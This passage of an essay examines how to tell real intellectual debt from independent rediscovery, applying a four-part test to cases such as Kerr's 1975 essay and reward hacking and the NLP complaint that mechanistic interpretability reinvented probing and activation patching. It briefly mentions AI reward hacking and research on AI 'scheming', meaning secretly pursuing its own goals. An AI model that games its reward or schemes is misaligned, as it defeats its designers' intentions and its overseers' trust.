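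Merton hoped that reviewers would enforce the norm. Reviewers in the survey most often said that they checked reference lists for missing related work. But reviewers, like LessWrong's commenters, can notice that a work is missing only if they know it.

### How an idea can appear without its source

Two papers can contain the same idea without any connection between them. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists made them again after his death. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's hypothesis that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning that several people could make it independently. On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once. The idea of multiple discovery was itself put forward many times. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had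 all pointed out multiples over the previous century and a half.

If Merton was right, a shared idea is weak evidence of intellectual debt. His hypothesis is most plausible when the facts allow few possible answers, as when two chemists study the same gas. It is less convincing for an unusual metaphor or a way of dividing a subject into categories, since two people could divide the same subject very differently and both be right.

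Merton also explained how a real debt can disappear from reference lists. He used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Often they first cite the textbook or review where they found the idea, and eventually they cite nothing. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, describes this happening to Merton's own ideas, which became part of ordinary sociology without continuing attribution. For example, few people who use his phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" give a reference for it.

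A missing citation therefore has at least six possible explanations:

| Explanation | Is there a debt? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The author didn't know the work, and the paper lacks its idea | No | The author's other papers and talks never touch on the subject |
| The author had the same idea independently | No | Dated notes or drafts show how the author arrived at it |
| The idea came through an intermediary | Yes, indirectly | The paper cites or thanks someone who had used the earlier work |
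| The idea has become common knowledge | Usually, but a remote one | Textbooks and papers routinely use the idea without a source |
| There was no room for the reference | Yes | A longer version of the paper includes it |
| The author left it out deliberately | Yes | An earlier draft or private message acknowledges the source |

All six look the same in a citation count. Dated posts and comments on public forums, which citation databases mostly ignore, could help to tell the six apart because they sometimes show who told whom about an idea. An author's response to a correction is also informative, since someone who didn't know about a precedent can add it to the next version of a preprint.

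### A test for debt

A claim of debt should meet four conditions:

1. **Priority.** The earlier work came first.
2. **Access.** The later author could have got the idea from it, directly or through someone else.
3. **Shared detail.** The two works have something specific in common, beyond a general idea.
4. **Difference.** The later work would have been different without the earlier one.

It is usually easiest to establish that the uncited work came first, though a preprint or forum post can be months older than the published paper. Access is harder to show, because the fact that an article was freely available online is very weak evidence that a particular person read it. A shared supervisor, a seminar or a citation in the author's earlier work would be better evidence.

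Shared mistakes are especially useful for the third condition, because two people are much less likely to make the same odd mistake independently than to reach the same correct result. An unusual term or example can serve the same purpose. The repeated wrong title therefore shows that the citation was copied, though not whether anyone read the paper.

The condition about difference should require that the earlier work actually contributed to the later one, not that the author would have failed without it. Suppose a researcher learns an idea from a colleague on Monday and would otherwise have found it in a blog post on Tuesday. The paper would have been the same without the colleague, but the researcher clearly still owes the colleague something. If a debt required that the author would have failed without the earlier work, there would be almost no intellectual debts under Merton's hypothesis,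 which holds that someone would have made most discoveries sooner or later.

The test can be applied to reward misspecification, the problem of rewarding a system for something other than what its designers want. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay called *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Its title could also describe reward hacking, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Kerr's essay came 41 years earlier, and AI researchers could have read it. But the resemblance is between general ideas, and people who train machines to maximise a score can discover for themselves that the machines exploit it. To show a debt, a critic would need a more specific link, such as one of Kerr's examples reappearing in the AI literature or an author who recalled reading him.

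A debt to Charles Goodhart is easier to show. A safety researcher who writes "Goodhart's law" must have got at least the name from someone who knew of his work, since nobody invents that name independently. Using the name therefore shows both access and a shared detail, and it also gives Goodhart some credit.

### The complaint about interpretability

The best-documented complaint of rediscovery comes from NLP researchers and concerns mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its history in *Mechanistic?* (2024). NLP researchers were publishing studies of the inner workings of neural networks by 2016 and held a dedicated workshop in 2018. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models at OpenAI, to distinguish it from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The approach was new in computer vision, but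 in 2021 the research moved to language models, where other researchers already had similar aims and methods.

Complaints about overlooked earlier work became common in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, welcomed one new paper as important but said it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see what information it contains, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

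It isn't always clear who the complaints are about. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper Belinkov criticised, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers partly by their networks and backgrounds, because the methods overlap too much to separate the two groups.

The four conditions give different results for different methods:

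| Later work | Earlier work in NLP | Does the evidence show a debt? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes used in mechanistic interpretability | Probing, from 2016 | Probably, since the name and method are the same |
| Activation patching, as described in a 2022 guide | Two papers from 2020 | Possibly, through an intermediary |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023), which break a network's activity into simpler features | Sparse encodings, from 2018 | No, only that the earlier work has priority |
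| Induction heads (2022), parts of a network that work together to continue a repeated pattern | Studies of individual attention heads (2019) | At most a partial one, since the finding about pairs was new |

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes researchers in that field as having adopted probing, a method that existed long before. Adopting a method implies a debt, whereas reinvention, the word in Andreas's joke, implies that there wasn't one. Some researchers may have adopted probing while others reinvented it, so a critic would have to trace particular papers to establish a debt.

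Activation patching shows how credit can stop at an intermediary. The technique copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which of them change the output. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, attributed it in his 2022 guide to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two papers had already applied it in 2020. A study that only checked whether Nanda cited a source would find no problem. His guide owes the 2020 papers an indirect debt if the 2022 paper took the technique from them, but otherwise they only have priority.

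Saphra and Wiegreffe each co-wrote some of the earlier work they list, so they have a stake in the argument and could easily see their own ideas in other people's papers. But they name the precedents, so anyone can compare them with the newer work, and they credit the newcomers with popularizing the subject and making discoveries that excited NLP researchers.

*Unboxing the Black Box* reports one reply from mechanistic interpretability researchers, who argued that their detailed explanations give deeper insight into how models behave. That may be true, but it doesn't address a complaint about credit, because researchers can improve on an old method and still cite it.

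Mutual ignorance is a better defence for a missing citation. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers didn't know about it. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. The newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because of a lack of interest.

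The ignorance was mutual, but the NLP literature was easier to find. NLP researchers had published in conference proceedings that anyone could search, whereas an outsider could hardly have found a discussion on a private chat server. Even after mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to general machine learning conferences, they mostly stayed away from specialist NLP venues, as Nanda conceded. An NLP association's restrictions on preprints, since dropped, had discouraged them. Transformer reports that safety researchers outside universities also said they avoided academic venues because they didn't know how to write machine learning papers and were too busy.

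### The cost of neglect without debt

Researchers who don't know a relevant literature can waste months repeating its mistakes, so critics of AI safety can have a serious complaint without proving an intellectual debt.

Probing is a good example. Early studies seemed to show that networks had learned a lot about grammar. Other NLP researchers then found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a successful probe meant little without a proper baseline. They also developed experiments to test whether a model actually used the information a probe had found. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer methods such as sparse autoencoders have many of the same problems, and researchers are again calling for causal tests. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language models in 2021 or 2022, so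 a newcomer who relies on them may not learn about the earlier debate.

Transformer describes a similar warning in a 2025 paper, which argues that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, risks repeating the failures of ape language research about 50 years earlier. The concern is that a close-knit group of researchers who expect to find rogue behaviour will read too much into what they see. The ape researchers' experience can be useful to AI safety researchers even if they borrowed nothing from it.

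Citations influence who gets jobs and grants, so an accidental omission harms the uncited researcher as much as a deliberate one. Interpretability funding has tended to go to work that uses the newer label. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions for mechanistic interpretability research, and that many NLP researchers have started using the term. Some of them had been doing comparable work for years under another name.

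The defence has some merit too. Independent rediscovery can confirm a result, and researchers who don't know an old debate well may approach it differently. Nobody can read everything, especially in a hurry. But urgency is also a reason to avoid spending six months on something already known. A week spent searching the literature saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 26 chance of preventing six months of duplicated work.

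Researchers who have been told about a close precedent can no longer say they left it out because they didn't know about it, and adding a reference to a preprint takes a few minutes.
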